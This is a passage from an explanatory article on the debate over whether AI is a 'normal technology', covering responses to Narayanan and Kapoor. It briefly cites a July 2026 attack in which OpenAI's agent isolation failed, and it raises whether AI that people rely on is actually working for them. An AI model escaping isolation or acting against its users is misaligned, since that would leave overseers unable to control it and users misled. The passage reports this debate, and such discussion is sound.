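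Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends not only on biology but also on the tools people have mastered, including AI, so progress in AI can improve both sides of the comparison. Their reply resembles Barak and Edelman's argument and has the same weakness. If people increasingly rely on AI to do the thinking, whether the AI is working for them matters more than how well they and the AI perform together.

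Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The July 2026 attack casts some doubt on this claim, because OpenAI meant to isolate its agents and failed. They could reply that better security would have prevented the attack, but a leading AI company evidently found such security hard to get right.

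The disagreement was still unresolved in 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question in the debate. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes it just another tool. It also accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also argues that nobody can treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects.

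Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing nor an impressive new model should change anyone's mind about their view, because they expect the obstacles to lie outside the technology. As a test of their view, they plan to turn their project for measuring AI agents into an early warning system that would report when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. If agents reached that point and the fields changed quickly, their claim that institutions and customs slow AI down would be seriously undermined.
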